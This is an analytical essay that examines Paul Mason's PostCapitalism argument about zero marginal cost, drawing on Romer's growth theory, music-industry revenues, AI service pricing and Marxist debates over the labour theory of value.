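# Paul Mason's PostCapitalism on information goods, zero marginal cost and the price mechanism

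## The book and the outline of its argument

*PostCapitalism: A Guide to Our Future* (2015), by the British journalist Paul Mason, is about the effect of information technology on capitalism. Mason was then economics editor of Channel 4 News and had a past on the far left. A review in New Left Review quotes his claim to have been "a Marxist at 16, a Trotskyist at 19". The book starts from the financial crisis of 2008 and tries to explain why the economy has stagnated since and what might replace it. LSE's *Postcapitalism* (2015), the notice for a lecture Mason gave that November, summarises the thesis that information technology tends to push the value of much of what people make towards zero, and could thereby destroy an economy of markets, wages and private ownership. Mason uses "postcapitalism" to mean an economy in which those three no longer dominate.

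### Terms

The argument uses three terms from economics. An information good is one whose useful content people can store as data and copy, such as a music file, a computer program or a design for a machine part. A fixed cost does not depend on how many units the producer makes. Recording an album, for example, costs the same whether it sells ten copies or ten million. Marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit once production is running. One more cheeseburger requires another patty, another bun and a few minutes of a cook's time, while one more copy of a music file requires only a tiny amount of electricity and storage.

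The file is also non-rival, meaning that one person can use it without leaving less for anyone else. A cheeseburger is rival because once one person eats it, nobody else can. DeLong and Froomkin write in *Speculative Micro* that making enough of a rival good for two million people takes at least twice the resources of making enough for one million. Their other test is excludability, which means that the seller can withhold the good, by law or by technical means, from people who do not pay. A burger bar can keep the burger behind the counter until the customer pays, but a record company needs copyright or a digital lock, and either may fail.

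Much of Mason's case depends on how long firms can keep excluding people who don't pay for information goods, since this exclusion lets firms charge for them. The media scholar Christian Fuchs, in *Henryk Grossmann 2.0*, reports that Mason treats information goods as both non-rival and non-excludable (p. 118). The economist Hal Varian, in a passage reproduced in Still Titled's *hal varian on information goods presaging a discussion on news* (2009), says they are typically non-rival but only sometimes non-excludable.

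The price mechanism is the way market prices respond to supply and demand and so guide what producers make and who gets it. If burgers run short at lunchtime, the price can rise, which leads some customers to eat something else and gives the kitchen a reason to make more. Copies of a song never run short, so its price cannot reflect a shortage.

### The argument in six premises

Mason argues that postcapitalism is possible because of three effects that information technology has had since about 1990 (p. xv). First, it has blurred the line between work and free time, which loosens the tie between hours worked and wages. Second, it has made information abundant, whereas markets ration scarce things. Third, people have begun to collaborate outside the market on mostly unpaid work whose product is open to all. The legal scholar Yochai Benkler named this peer production. Most of the economic argument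 rests on abundance. That argument has six premises, of which some are economic theory, some are factual claims that evidence could settle, and some are forecasts.

1. Anyone can copy an information good at almost no cost. Mason says that people can reproduce such goods "for free" (p. 117) and that they "exist in potentially unlimited quantities" (p. 163). David Parker, in *Postcapitalism*, stresses how far this reaches: it covers all software ever written, including the programs inside larger machines, as well as pirated television. The claim is empirical and the least disputed of the six, though "free" slightly overstates it. Even a music pirate, as Joseph Choonara (2015), in *Brand new, you're retro*, points out, needs a computer and an electricity supply.

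2. Competition drives price towards marginal cost. This is textbook theory. As long as a seller charges more than the next copy costs to make, a rival can undercut the price and still gain from the sale. When the next copy costs nothing, the undercutting has no floor above zero, and Mason concludes that the price model "breaks down" (p. 169). Varian reasons the same way as far as the zero, observes that such a price leaves nothing to pay off the fixed cost, and asks how anyone manages to sell information at all. His answer is that sellers rarely face a competitive market, because information goods differ so much from one another. The theory therefore holds on a condition, that competitors offer close substitutes. Mason also says that markets push marginal cost itself down over time (p. 120), which is a factual claim about technology and needs separate evidence.

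3. Information enters the production of physical goods and cheapens them too. One of Mason's examples, which Brett Heino (2016), in *Surveying PostCapitalism*, picks out, is the jet engine, whose design information technology has transformed. Software now forms part of most machines, and it does not wear out, so it adds next to nothing to the cost of each item the machine makes. Mason offers a simple model in which this cheapening spreads until even labour and raw materials cost less. The mechanism is theory, and a contested one, since Mason derives it from the labour theory of value (the theory that a commodity's value is the labour time socially necessary to produce it) and from Marx's "Fragment on Machines". How much of a physical good's cost consists of information is an empirical matter. Mason goes on to predict that all future innovation will carry the same pull towards a zero price,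 biotechnology and space travel included. Choonara finds that idea "laughable" for fields so expensive.

4. Firms can keep prices up only through monopoly and legal restrictions on copying. Pete Green (2016), in *Paul Mason's PostCapitalism*, gives the reason they need to: companies such as Microsoft spend heavily on research and development, and would never recover the money in a competitive market. Their main protection is intellectual property, the legal rights, such as copyright and patents, to stop others copying or using information. The economist Diane Coyle's review, New Statesman's *New Times* (2015), sets it beside the enclosures of the 18th century, which turned hunting rabbits for the pot into poaching. The premise is theory again, with roots in Paul Romer's economics of ideas, and its weak spot is the word "only". A band's followers may pay for its album because no other album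 will do. Mason's own account also includes a further defence, according to Branko Milanovic, in *Will there be Postcapitalism?*: firms can move into parts of life that lay outside the market, for example by getting people to rent out their homes and cars.

5. These restrictions waste information and cannot last. The waste is standard theory. The American economist Kenneth Arrow observed in 1962 that a property right in an invention leads to under-use of the information precisely to the extent that the right works. Mason turns this round and infers that an economy making full use of information "cannot have a free market or absolute intellectual property rights" (p. 132). The inversion leaves something out, because Arrow also said that the property right supports the inventive work in the first place, and Mason's version keeps the cost of the right without its purpose. That the restrictions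 cannot last is a forecast. Milanovic reports three grounds for it: permanent monopoly would end technological progress, property rights in information are getting harder to enforce, and people will not put up with a charge on every ordinary human contact. Milanovic doubts the last of these, on the ground that people already put prices on their time and even their family relations without anyone making them.

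6. Production outside the market is already growing. Mason points to Wikipedia and free software, and writes of "[p]eer-produced free stuff" (p. 143). This is an empirical claim, and an awkward one to test, because unpaid work on a free product leaves no price for statisticians to record. The reviewer in New Left Review wonders whether the peer-to-peer economy is growing at all now that commercial platforms have fenced in most of the web, and guesses that the hours people give to free software are tiny beside the paid hours that go into proprietary code.

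Mason concludes from these that an economy based on information, whose products tend towards zero cost and whose property rights are weak, "cannot be a capitalist economy" (p. 175).

The theory of copying and competition does not by itself justify Mason's "cannot". It shows that sellers of information are under pressure, but to show impossibility he also needs the forecast that monopoly and intellectual property will fail. If firms can enforce their rights indefinitely, capitalism survives, though it is wasteful and perhaps stagnant. Mason comes close to describing this on the same page, where he writes of "an info-capitalism struggling to exist". He also doesn't expect the system to disappear unaided. He wants governments to break up or socialise the technology monopolies, pay everyone a basic income and support co-operatives. The New Left Review critic finds this hard to reconcile with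 the finality of the conclusion. The two are compatible if the claim is that capitalism cannot make good use of information, rather than that it must collapse by itself. But Mason often writes as if the stronger claim were true, and Owen Hatherley, reviewing *PostCapitalism* in the London Review of Books, notes a belief in historical necessity that most Marxists have learned to find embarrassing.

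### Long waves and the stalled fifth

Mason builds a theory of timing around his argument about prices. He draws on Nikolai Kondratieff, a Soviet economist whom Stalin's government executed in 1938. Kondratieff held that capitalist economies move in waves of about fifty years, with strong growth in one half of each wave and decline in the other. Mason counts four so far: 1790–1848, with steam power and the factory; 1848 to the mid-1890s, with railways and the telegraph; the 1890s to 1945, with electrical engineering and mass production; and the late 1940s to 2008, with transistors and automation. He argues that employers attacked wages during each decline, and that workers' resistance forced employers to adopt the new technologies and business methods that began the next wave. Under this account, the resistance collapsed in the 1980s, so employers could rely on cheap labour and the fourth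 wave lasted longer. The technologies of a fifth wave, including computer networks, mobile communications and information goods, appeared in the 1990s, but the wave did not bring the boom that should have followed and, in Mason's words, "has stalled" (p. 48).

Some reviewers miss Mason's claim that the fifth cycle has stalled. Milanovic writes that Mason places the world in the upswing of that cycle, and Choonara presents him as announcing the start of a fifth wave. Green corrected Choonara in the next issue of the same journal, and Citizen's Income Trust's *Paul Mason, Postcapitalism* also reports the stall. The mistake matters because an upswing would mean that information technology was renewing capitalism as steam and electricity once did, which would count heavily against Mason's conclusion.

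The stall is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it may seem. Fuchs notes that Mason gives two causes for it, neoliberalism (the free-market policies that governments adopted from around 1980) and information technology. If the defeat of the unions was enough to stop the fifth wave, free copying may have had little to do with it. David Tyfield (2016) explains the stall differently in *On Paul Mason's 'Post-Capitalism'*. Tyfield accepts the waves but argues, from work by economic historians, that steam and electricity did most for growth one wave later than the wave usually credited to them. If information technology follows the same course, its weak effect on growth so far is normal and a capitalist upswing is still to come, though Tyfield admits this is speculative.

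Whether the waves exist is also disputed. Smoothing random data can produce wave patterns, but Mason relies on a study by Andrey Korotayev and Sergey Tsirel that finds the waves in unsmoothed output figures. Choonara objects that capitalism has not lasted long enough to contain many fifty-year periods, and Fuchs objects that Mason's own fourth wave lasts sixty years (p. 72). A reader who rejects the waves can still accept what Mason says about prices, but not his reason for thinking that the slow growth since 2008 marks the end of a system and not just a bad period.

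### Rifkin's parallel thesis

The American writer Jeremy Rifkin had also connected free copying with the end of capitalism, in *The Zero Marginal Cost Society* (2014). Rifkin expects communication, energy and transport technologies to merge into an "Internet of things", a network of connected devices, and so to bring the marginal cost of producing and distributing information "to near zero". People would then produce more and more in "collaborative commons", and capitalism would give way to what he calls the Collaborative Age. Both books rely on the economics of copying and expect a better society to result. Mason adds the Marxist elements: the labour theory of value, the long waves and the role of workers' resistance in them.

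Fuchs charges both Mason and Rifkin with technological determinism, the belief that a technology by itself decides what kind of society follows. Techdirt's reviewer (2016) has a milder doubt, and agrees that information technology is pushing the cost of many things to zero and upsetting established businesses. In a review of Rifkin's book two years earlier, the same reviewer had asked whether this was the end of capitalism or merely a way to fix it, and has similar feelings about Mason's.

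## Zero marginal cost and the setting of prices

Mason's first two premises are that copying is nearly free and that competition drives price down to marginal cost. He therefore expects prices and eventually profits to fall, as the RSA's *Is it crunch time for capitalism* (2015) summarises. For the first premise he draws on the American economist Paul Romer, who wrote in *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) that once someone has paid to create a set of instructions, people can use them "over and over again at no additional cost" (p. S72). Mason infers that the price model "breaks down" when "you inject zero marginal cost products" into it (p. 169, quoted in Parker). Romer's model starts from the same fact, but in it inventors charge more than marginal cost and growth continues.

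### What Romer concluded

Romer wanted to explain why an hour's work in the United States produced ten times as much value as it had a century earlier. He began with three premises: better instructions for combining raw materials drive growth, people develop many of these instructions to make money, and instructions cost nothing to reuse. He argued that together these premises rule out an economy of price-takers, firms too small to influence the market price.

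Romer's example is a disk drive. Engineers spend 10,000 hours on the design, and a $10 million factory with 100 workers then makes 100,000 drives a year. To double output, the firm needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. He writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for non-rival inputs such as designs and X for rival ones such as factories and workers. Doubling X alone doubles output, so F(A, 2X) = 2F(A, X). Doubling A as well more than doubles output.

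The equation implies that if output rises in exact proportion to X, paying every worker and every machine the value of what they add uses up all the revenue and leaves nothing for the engineers. A firm that sold its drives at marginal cost could pay its wages and the interest on its factory but could never recover the cost of the design (p. S76), and up to this point Romer agrees with Mason.

They disagree about excludability. Romer points out that the owner of a computer program can use copyright law or encryption to stop others using it (p. S74). Exclusion is only partial, since rivals who can't make a patented widget can still read the patent and learn from it how to design something else (p. S84). In his model, a firm buys a design, holds the patent and charges a fixed multiple of marginal cost. The margin just covers the interest on what the firm paid for the design (p. S87). Economists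 call this monopolistic competition, because each firm is the only seller of its own product but anyone can bring out a different one. The stock of designs keeps growing, and the economy grows with it.

Romer finds that a fall in the cost of making each unit raises the net revenue from a design (p. S93), because the firm sells more units. Mason expects the reverse. But Romer's result does not fully apply to Mason's case, because in Romer's model each machine costs something to make, even though the design it is built from can be copied for free.

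Romer also assumes that patents last for ever and that new goods never closely resemble old ones, which he admits is unrealistic (p. S85). He therefore assumes, without showing, that the exclusion Mason expects to fail will last. The paper does show, however, that free reuse need not by itself end pricing. Romer has since defended the point by criticising Robert Lucas and others for trying to build theories of growth on perfect competition, according to Digitopoly's *The Romer Model turns 25* (2015).

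### An album that costs nothing to copy

An invented example covers the case that Romer's model leaves out. Suppose an album costs £100,000 to record and nothing to copy, and that 40,000 − 2,000p people will buy it at £p. Each £1 increase in price means 2,000 fewer buyers, and nobody buys at £20.

| Price | Buyers | Revenue | Profit | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 40,000 | £0 | −£100,000 | £0 |
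| about £2.93 | about 34,100 | £100,000 | £0 | about £8,600 |
| £10 | 20,000 | £200,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 |

The last column shows the benefit lost by people who don't buy because of the price. A price of £10 excludes 20,000 people, who value the album at between nothing and £10, or £5 on average. Supplying them would have cost nothing, so the lost benefit is £100,000.

Mason conflates three claims that the example separates. One is that a price equal to marginal cost cannot cover the fixed cost, which is true because at £0 the maker loses everything spent on the recording. Another is that any positive price wastes something, which is also true here because even the break-even price excludes nearly 6,000 people.

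The remaining claim, that no stable price can exist, does not follow. A seller charging £10 has no reason to change the price, because revenue would fall to £198,000 at either £9 or £11. A rival with a different album would take some of the buyers and lower the most profitable price, but not to zero. Only a rival selling the same file could start the undercutting that ends at zero, and cheap copying leads to such competition only if the seller cannot keep copiers out. Progressive Britain quotes Mason's concession that a new "cognitive capitalism" might emerge and stabilise, based on a mix of firms, markets and networked collaboration.

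The example also involves a waste that Mason does not address. Suppose the recording cost £250,000. Listeners would get £400,000 of benefit from the album if it were free, so it would be worth making, but nobody makes it because no single price brings in more than £200,000. Romer reaches a similar result for the whole economy, finding that too few people work in research, partly because inventors capture only a fraction of what their inventions are worth and partly because later researchers learn from those inventions without paying (p. S96). He would keep the prices and subsidise research.

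### How sellers recover the fixed cost

Romer's firms charge everyone the same price because he assumes they cannot monitor how customers use the product (p. S87). Real sellers can often charge different customers different prices, which reduces the waste as well as raising profit.

One method is to sell different versions at different prices. Suppose the record company releases the album at £12 and cuts the price to £6 six months later. If the keenest listeners refuse to wait, 16,000 people pay £12 and another 12,000 pay £6. The lost benefit falls from £100,000 to £36,000, and revenue rises to £264,000, which covers the album's £250,000 cost, so it gets made. The method fails if too many of the keenest listeners wait for the lower price, so sellers add bonus tracks to the expensive version or leave something out of the cheaper one.

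Bundling can earn a seller more when buyers' tastes differ. Ann would pay £12 for a jazz album and £4 for a folk album, while Ben would pay £4 for the jazz and £12 for the folk. If the shop sells the albums separately, its best price is £12 each. Ann buys the jazz, Ben buys the folk, and the shop takes £24. If it sells the pair for £16, Ann and Ben each buy both albums and the shop takes £32. An extra file costs nothing to supply, so a seller can put almost anything into the bundle.

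A music subscription is the extreme form of bundling, since it sells a whole catalogue by the month. Once a listener has paid, each additional song is free, so its price equals its marginal cost, as the textbook recommends, and the monthly fee pays for the recordings. People who will not pay the fee still go without, unless the service offers a free version with advertising. It then sells their attention to advertisers, because attention, unlike the songs, is scarce.

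### Information about goods and information as a good

Mason's essay for the Guardian, which ZNetwork republished as *The end of capitalism has begun*, makes the broader claim that information is "corroding the market's ability to form prices correctly". The same sentence appears in the book, and Coyle thinks it gets the role of information backwards. Markets depend on information, and prices go wrong where it is missing. A used-car buyer who cannot tell a sound engine from a failing one will not pay full price for either.

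Mason's best reply is that information about goods differs from information sold as a good. A mechanic's report on the engine helps buyer and seller agree on a price for the car. The software that controls the engine is itself a product, and raises the same problem as the album. Having better-informed buyers does not help its maker recover the cost of writing it. So Coyle's remark is correct, but on a charitable reading Mason was not making the claim it addresses.

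Coyle also argues that Mason's examples here are digital monopolies, and that monopolies are the opposite of markets. On this view, Mason blames the market for what happens when firms do not face competition. But if Romer is right, anyone who makes an information good for profit needs at least a little power over its price, so a perfectly competitive market cannot supply such goods. To that extent, Mason has found a real difficulty.

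In *The left's unwitting conversion to neoliberal economics*, the free-market critic Ryan Bourne of the Institute of Economic Affairs denies that goods without a price threaten capitalism. He argues that economists such as Milton Friedman wanted economic activity to be voluntary and did not mind whether it was commercial. Wikipedia is voluntary, and its founder Jimmy Wales calls himself a libertarian. Bourne adds that Airbnb and Uber extend the market by bringing people's homes and cars into it.

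That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks free-marketeers must dislike free things. It is a weaker answer to Mason's worry about where profits and wages will come from if many products are free. An entirely voluntary economy could still have very little profit. Airbnb and Uber also don't test the argument about copying, because a spare room is a rival good.

### Recorded music since 2015

Music is the obvious test, since Mason uses iTunes as an example and writes that Apple's real mission is "to prevent the abundance of music" (p. 119). The example seemed to support him because, according to Andrew Jackson's summary of the book on the P2P Foundation's site, Apple supplied more than 70 per cent of the world's digital music, and its power to charge depended on low prices, that market share and copyrights that others could contest.

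Mason was right that the download shop was fragile. *Digital music revenues top physical sales* (2016), from 24/7 Wall St., reports that downloads brought in $3 billion in 2015 and were already falling by a tenth a year. By 2025 downloads and other minor digital formats made up 2.5 per cent of the industry's revenue, or about $0.8 billion, according to the *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) from IFPI, the record companies' international trade body.

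But recorded-music revenue rose from $15 billion in 2015 to $31.7 billion in 2025, even as downloads declined, and IFPI counts eleven years of growth in a row. Streaming revenue grew from $2.9 billion to over $22 billion. Paid subscriptions now provide 52.4 per cent of the total and have 837 million users, or about $20 per user for the year. Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026* notes that these are wholesale figures, so listeners paid more than that. Record companies are also paying their fixed costs, including $8.1 billion in 2024 for marketing and for finding and developing artists.

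The recovery is less impressive over a longer period. DW's *Global music sales rise* (2016) put the industry's 2015 revenue a third below its level in the late 1990s, which implies a peak of around $22 billion. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since then, so that peak would be over $40 billion in today's money. Free copying probably shrank the business permanently, but it did not bring its revenue close to zero.

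Mason could also point to how streaming services pay rights holders. The money comes from a finite pool of revenue, so an extra play of one song slightly reduces what all the others earn. Subscribers pay no more for a hit than for an obscure B-side. The price mechanism now operates on the monthly fee rather than on each song, and that has been enough to keep three large record companies profitable.

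### AI services

AI services fit Mason's forecast better than music does, and their price has fallen much faster. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. They found that this cost falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, and they suggest that companies can charge a premium only briefly before competition and better technology remove it. This is an example of Mason's second premise, and also some evidence for his separate claim that marginal cost itself falls over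 time.

Revenue rose while prices fell. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026, according to a report on its stock-market filing (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue between the second and third quarters of 2026, but growth in use far outweighed them. Customers bought many more answers, and many bought them from newer and better models, so they spent more even though the price of last year's quality had fallen.

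These services also differ from albums in having a marginal cost well above zero. Copying a trained model's weights, the file of numbers it consists of, costs almost nothing, but every answer uses electricity and capacity on expensive chips. A chip can work on many customers' questions at once, but its total capacity is limited, and whatever one answer uses is unavailable for another. Computing power is therefore a rival good, unlike the weights. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes, with a smaller part from subscriptions. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter, although some of that presumably went on developing new models. The company made an operating loss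 of $567 million and mainly blamed the high price of computing power rented at short notice.

AI prices can respond to the scarcity of computing power. *The Price of Intelligence*, in Zhou Zhou's newsletter China Tech Bite (2026), reports that Chinese AI companies have cut some prices by as much as 99 per cent over six months, but have also begun to charge different rates at peak and off-peak hours, as electricity companies do.

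One Chinese company has come close to running Mason's experiment. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu put its model GLM 5.3 Flash on sale through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and on the same day published the weights for anyone to copy. In an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn about another Epoch AI study, Zhang Yaqi reports that twelve rivals were selling the same model within a day and 26 by mid-September, eight of them for less than Zhipu charged. Zhipu's share of the model's use on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent in twenty days, while total use rose by 17 per cent.

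With identical copies on sale, the maker lost most of the business almost immediately, much as premise 2 predicts. The price still had a floor because each of the 26 sellers had to pay for chips, but that floor covered only the cost of answering questions, not the cost of training the model. Romer's disk-drive firm is in the same position when its price covers the factory but not the engineers.

Anthropic avoids this by keeping its weights secret. A competitor can still offer a free model that does much the same job, but the economist Alex Tabarrok thinks the danger to the leading companies is smaller than it looks. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), he points out that their newer models are better than the old ones and cheaper to run at any given level of performance. A free copy of an older model may therefore cost more to use than a new paid one.

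## The labour theory of value and the spread to physical goods

Mason's third premise is that the effect of free copying spreads to physical goods, because software is now part of the machines that make everything else. If free copying affected only the information sector, it would hurt publishers and record companies but leave capitalism much as it was, because songs and computer programs are a small part of what an economy produces. Doug Henwood, in Bookforum's *Comrades in Digits*, put the whole American information sector at about 5 per cent of the economy, against 12 per cent for manufacturing. To show how the effect spreads, Mason turns from textbook economics to the labour theory of value.

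### What workers add and what machines pass on

As Mason presents the theory, only the hours of labour that are normal for the industry count towards a commodity's value (p. 150), so a slow worker does not make a more valuable shirt. The total includes the hours that went into tools and materials. A machine adds no new value, but as it wears out it gradually passes on the value that earlier workers put into it. Living workers create more new value than their wages are worth, and profit comes from the difference. Choonara, otherwise a severe critic, says Mason explains this "with admirable clarity".

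Suppose that building a woodworking machine takes 10,000 hours of labour, and that the machine makes 1,000 chairs before it wears out. Machine wear then adds 10 hours to the value of each chair, the materials add 5 and the joiner's work adds 5, for a total of 20. If better software let the machine make a million chairs, wear would add only 36 seconds to each. In the extreme case, Mason says, a machine that lasts for ever or takes no labour to make cannot add any hours to its products (p. 167). He thinks software is such a machine. With one, the chair's value would fall from 20 hours to 10, and it could fall further only if the materials or the joinery took less labour.

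Mason could have made much of this argument with marginal-utility economics, the basis of modern textbooks, which explains a price by what buyers would pay for one more unit of something scarce. According to Parker, he needs Marx because he thinks marginalism cannot handle abundance. The labour theory, by contrast, predicts that value disappears when production needs no labour, and so predicts when the theory will cease to apply.

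Mason is unfair to the textbooks here. Marginal-utility theory explains that air is useful but normally free because nobody pays for a little more of something already plentiful. The Marxist blogger Boffy (2018), in *Paul Mason's Postcapitalism - A Detailed Critique*, points out that orthodox economists developed models for goods with zero marginal cost more than fifty years ago. Mason would have a better case if he meant only that marginalism poorly explains how a whole economy changes over time, but Romer used its tools to build a theory of long-run growth.

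### Mason's model of the spread

Mason's model counts 200 hours of labour for each of four inputs: capital (meaning machine wear), energy, materials and labour. He leaves out profit. He then supposes that the machine lasts for ever, so the hours for capital drop to zero and the total falls from 800 to 600. In the next period the hours for labour fall as well, because "the hours needed to reproduce labour are reduced" (p. 170). Workers live on goods that such machines make, so keeping a worker fed, clothed and housed takes fewer hours. The hours for energy and materials then fall in the same way.

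The book adds that energy and raw materials stay scarce, so not everything becomes free in the model. This partly answers the objection in The National's *Zero hour for production costs in Paul Mason's new book Postcapitalism* that a rocket needs a great deal of energy to leave the atmosphere and that copying files does not make energy free. The objection still counts against Mason's more sweeping remarks about space travel.

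Boffy finds a more serious fault in the labour line. Marx distinguished labour, the work people do, from labour-power, their capacity to work, which employers buy with wages. If people work for 200 hours, they add 200 hours of value, however little their food costs. Cheaper food lets the employer pay them less, and the saving becomes profit. In Boffy's corrected version, wages fall to 150 hours and the employer, who had no profit before, makes 50 on an outlay of 550, a return of about 9 per cent. If energy and materials also fall to 150 each, the return rises to 11 per cent.

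Boffy finds the same confusion in Mason's example of a T-shirt from Bangladesh, where the minimum wage was 28 US cents an hour. Mason uses that wage to convert labour hours into money. A shirt that took ten hours would then be worth $2.80, which is what the worker earns, and the factory owner would get nothing.

Boffy is right by Marx's rules. His correction preserves most of the fall in the product's value, which still drops from 800 hours to 500, but it removes the reason to think that free machines reduce profit. For the labour line to fall, machines have to replace workers as well as make their groceries cheaper. Mason believes they will, writing that information "eradicates the need for labour on an incalculable scale" (p. 165, quoted in Fuchs).

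### The Fragment on Machines

Mason finds support for this in the "Fragment on Machines", a few pages from notebooks that Marx filled in 1857 and 1858 and never published. Marx describes industry in which machinery comes to dominate the worker and science matters more to output than the hours worked. He calls the social knowledge behind this the "general intellect". Pasquinelli (2019) traces the idea to an 1824 book by the utopian socialist William Thompson, who also argued there that knowledge could become a power hostile to workers once machines had taken it from them.

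In the notebooks published as *Grundrisse*, Marx (1973) writes that once direct labour is no longer the main source of wealth, "labour time ceases and must cease to be its measure" (p. 705), and production for exchange breaks down. Mason takes this as a forecast of what information technology is doing to capitalism now.

Fuchs replies that Marx was describing the end of value after capitalism, not within it. Three pages later, Marx specifies that the "mass of workers" has taken possession of its own surplus labour (p. 708), which does not happen while employers own the factories. In support, Fuchs cites Roman Rosdolsky, who wrote a major study of the *Grundrisse* and held that Marx meant that value would wither away under socialism. He also cites Moishe Postone, who argued that capitalism makes its own replacement possible but "does not automatically evolve into something else".

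The text supports Fuchs more than Mason on this point, though it gives Mason some support. Choonara, who largely shares Fuchs's reading, quotes Marx's remark that capital is a "moving contradiction", because it pushes labour time down to a minimum while still using labour time to measure wealth. This contradiction exists within capitalism and resembles the one Mason describes. But the passage does not support the further claim that value vanishes while capitalism is still running and that this brings the system down.

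But elsewhere in the notebooks, Marx asks what would happen if capital could get its instruments of production for nothing, and answers that surplus value would rise "without the slightest cost to capital". Boffy quotes this passage to show that industrial capitalists would welcome Mason's free machine.

The Fragment may not prove much. Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, argues that its main theme is fixed capital (machinery and other lasting equipment), that Marx used the term "general intellect" nowhere else, and that the piece does not fit with the rest of his thought. Choonara advises caution with the notebooks as a whole, and quotes the American Marxist Hal Draper's view that they reflect "carbuncles and insomnia as well as a train of thought". Whether machines are making labour unnecessary is a separate question that requires data.

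### Is labour disappearing?

Hours worked at German firms in IT and other information services rose 40 per cent, from 765 million in 2000 to 1.069 billion in 2010. Fuchs gives these figures to show that software firms keep releasing new versions and updates and supporting customers, rather than writing a program once and then just selling copies. The figures are good evidence that producing information still takes plenty of work. They are weaker evidence about premise 3, which concerns the labour that goes into chairs and jet engines, because programmers' hours might well rise if software were replacing workers elsewhere.

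Fuchs also cites technology companies' 2015 profits as a sign that labour time still governs value. These included $44.5 billion at Apple, $20.7 billion at Microsoft and $13.7 billion at Google. But Mason expects large profits wherever firms hold a monopoly over information, so these figures are consistent with both views.

Choonara reports that by 2013, 1.6 billion people worldwide worked for wages, for the first time outnumbering everyone who worked in other ways. This counts against the idea that capitalism is already starting to do without workers, though it does not measure the labour in each product. A furniture industry that halves the hours in a chair and sells twice as many chairs still needs just as many joiners. Henwood's American figures also count against the idea. When he wrote, the country had about 1.5 million programmers and software developers, almost twice as many truck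 drivers, and nearly ten times as many people preparing and serving food.

Choonara's other objection concerns hardware. Mason says that old software could run for ever if someone could find the right hardware for it (p. 164), and Choonara thinks that this condition undermines Mason's argument. Computers have become cheaper, but the total value of fixed capital across the economy was still rising when Choonara wrote, as it had for a century. The sums AI companies now spend on chips strengthen his point.

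Software can also lose its value without wearing out. Mason discusses the programs that run a pressing shop (pp. 168–9), and Boffy replies that their makers have less to fear from piracy than from a rival's better program, which would make theirs worthless at once. Suppose the chair-making software took 1,000 hours to write and a better program replaces it after 2,000 chairs. It then adds half an hour of labour to the value of each chair, a small amount that Mason's argument treats as zero.

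### Profits across the whole economy

Green thinks Choonara misreads Mason as saying that information is making value irrelevant. In Green's view, cheap copying confirms Marx's theory, because a copy takes almost no labour to produce and so has almost no value. Choonara relies on another Marxist, Guglielmo Carchedi, who spreads the whole cost of a product over the units sold. If an album took 2,000 hours to record and sold 40,000 copies, each copy would contain three minutes of labour by Carchedi's method and practically none by Green's.

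The difference between these methods is the fixed cost, which the record company cannot recover if competition sets the price. Green sees this as the real danger to technology firms. He compares them with 19th-century American railways, which also had high fixed costs and low marginal costs, and which survived by forming monopolies. The comparison helps Mason because it shows that the danger is real, but it also shows that capitalist firms have faced it before.

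Green says in passing that cheaper fixed capital is "not the critical argument". His reply therefore defends what Mason says about files, but leaves the spread to physical goods with little support.

Whether the spread would reduce profits depends on which costs fall. Suppose the joiner's wages are always worth three-fifths of the hours worked and the employer keeps the rest. The table shows the figures for one chair in hours of labour, where outlay is the chair's value minus the profit.

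| Change | Machine wear | Materials | Joiner's work | Value of chair | Profit | Profit as share of outlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 2 | 11% |
| Machine costs almost nothing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 2 | 25% |
| Joiner works one hour, not five | 0 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0.4 | 7% |
| Materials also get cheaper | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 25% |

The free machine more than doubles the return, because the employer makes the same profit on a smaller outlay. Replacing most of the joiner's work then cuts the return to 7 per cent, which is the effect Mason needs. But materials also get cheaper in his model, which brings the return back to 25 per cent. Marxists have long counted cheaper inputs among the forces that offset falling profit rates. Choonara calls the cheapening of fixed capital the most important of them, although it hurts firms that bought their equipment before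 the price fell.

Profit per chair is still only a fifth of what it was, so the firm must sell five times as many chairs to make the same total. If people already have enough chairs, its owners need something else to sell. This gives Mason a real argument that capitalism will decline in the long run, but not that it will end, because profit per chair can keep shrinking without reaching zero as long as someone does some of the work. Capitalism might become steadily less profitable for a very long time, or cheaper inputs might revive it for a while.

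The table also holds constant workers' share of the value they create. Fuchs, who compares Mason to the Marxist economist Henryk Grossmann, finds the same weakness in Grossmann's work. In a calculation Grossmann published in 1929, capitalism broke down after 35 years, partly because he held the rate of exploitation constant. In practice, employers can try to raise that rate. If cheaper goods allowed the chair firm to pay lower wages, its profits would be higher than those in the table.

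A single firm can also prosper with hardly any workers. Choonara explains that, for Marx, exploited labour creates one pool of profit for the whole economy, and competition shares it out according to how much capital each firm has invested. An automated chair factory would draw on profits that workers had created elsewhere, so profit depends on the amount of labour in the whole economy. This sharing means that the prices of individual products no longer match the hours of labour that went into them. Economists call the difficulty of deriving prices from labour hours the transformation problem. Progressive Britain complains that Mason skips the debate and simply assures readers that someone has solved it.

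Much of Mason's case does not depend on the labour theory. Ordinary economics also predicts that, under competition, a file anyone can copy will have a price near zero, and a chair will be cheaper when the machine that makes it costs less. Milanovic summarises the argument in terms of economies of scale and deliberately leaves the labour theory aside.

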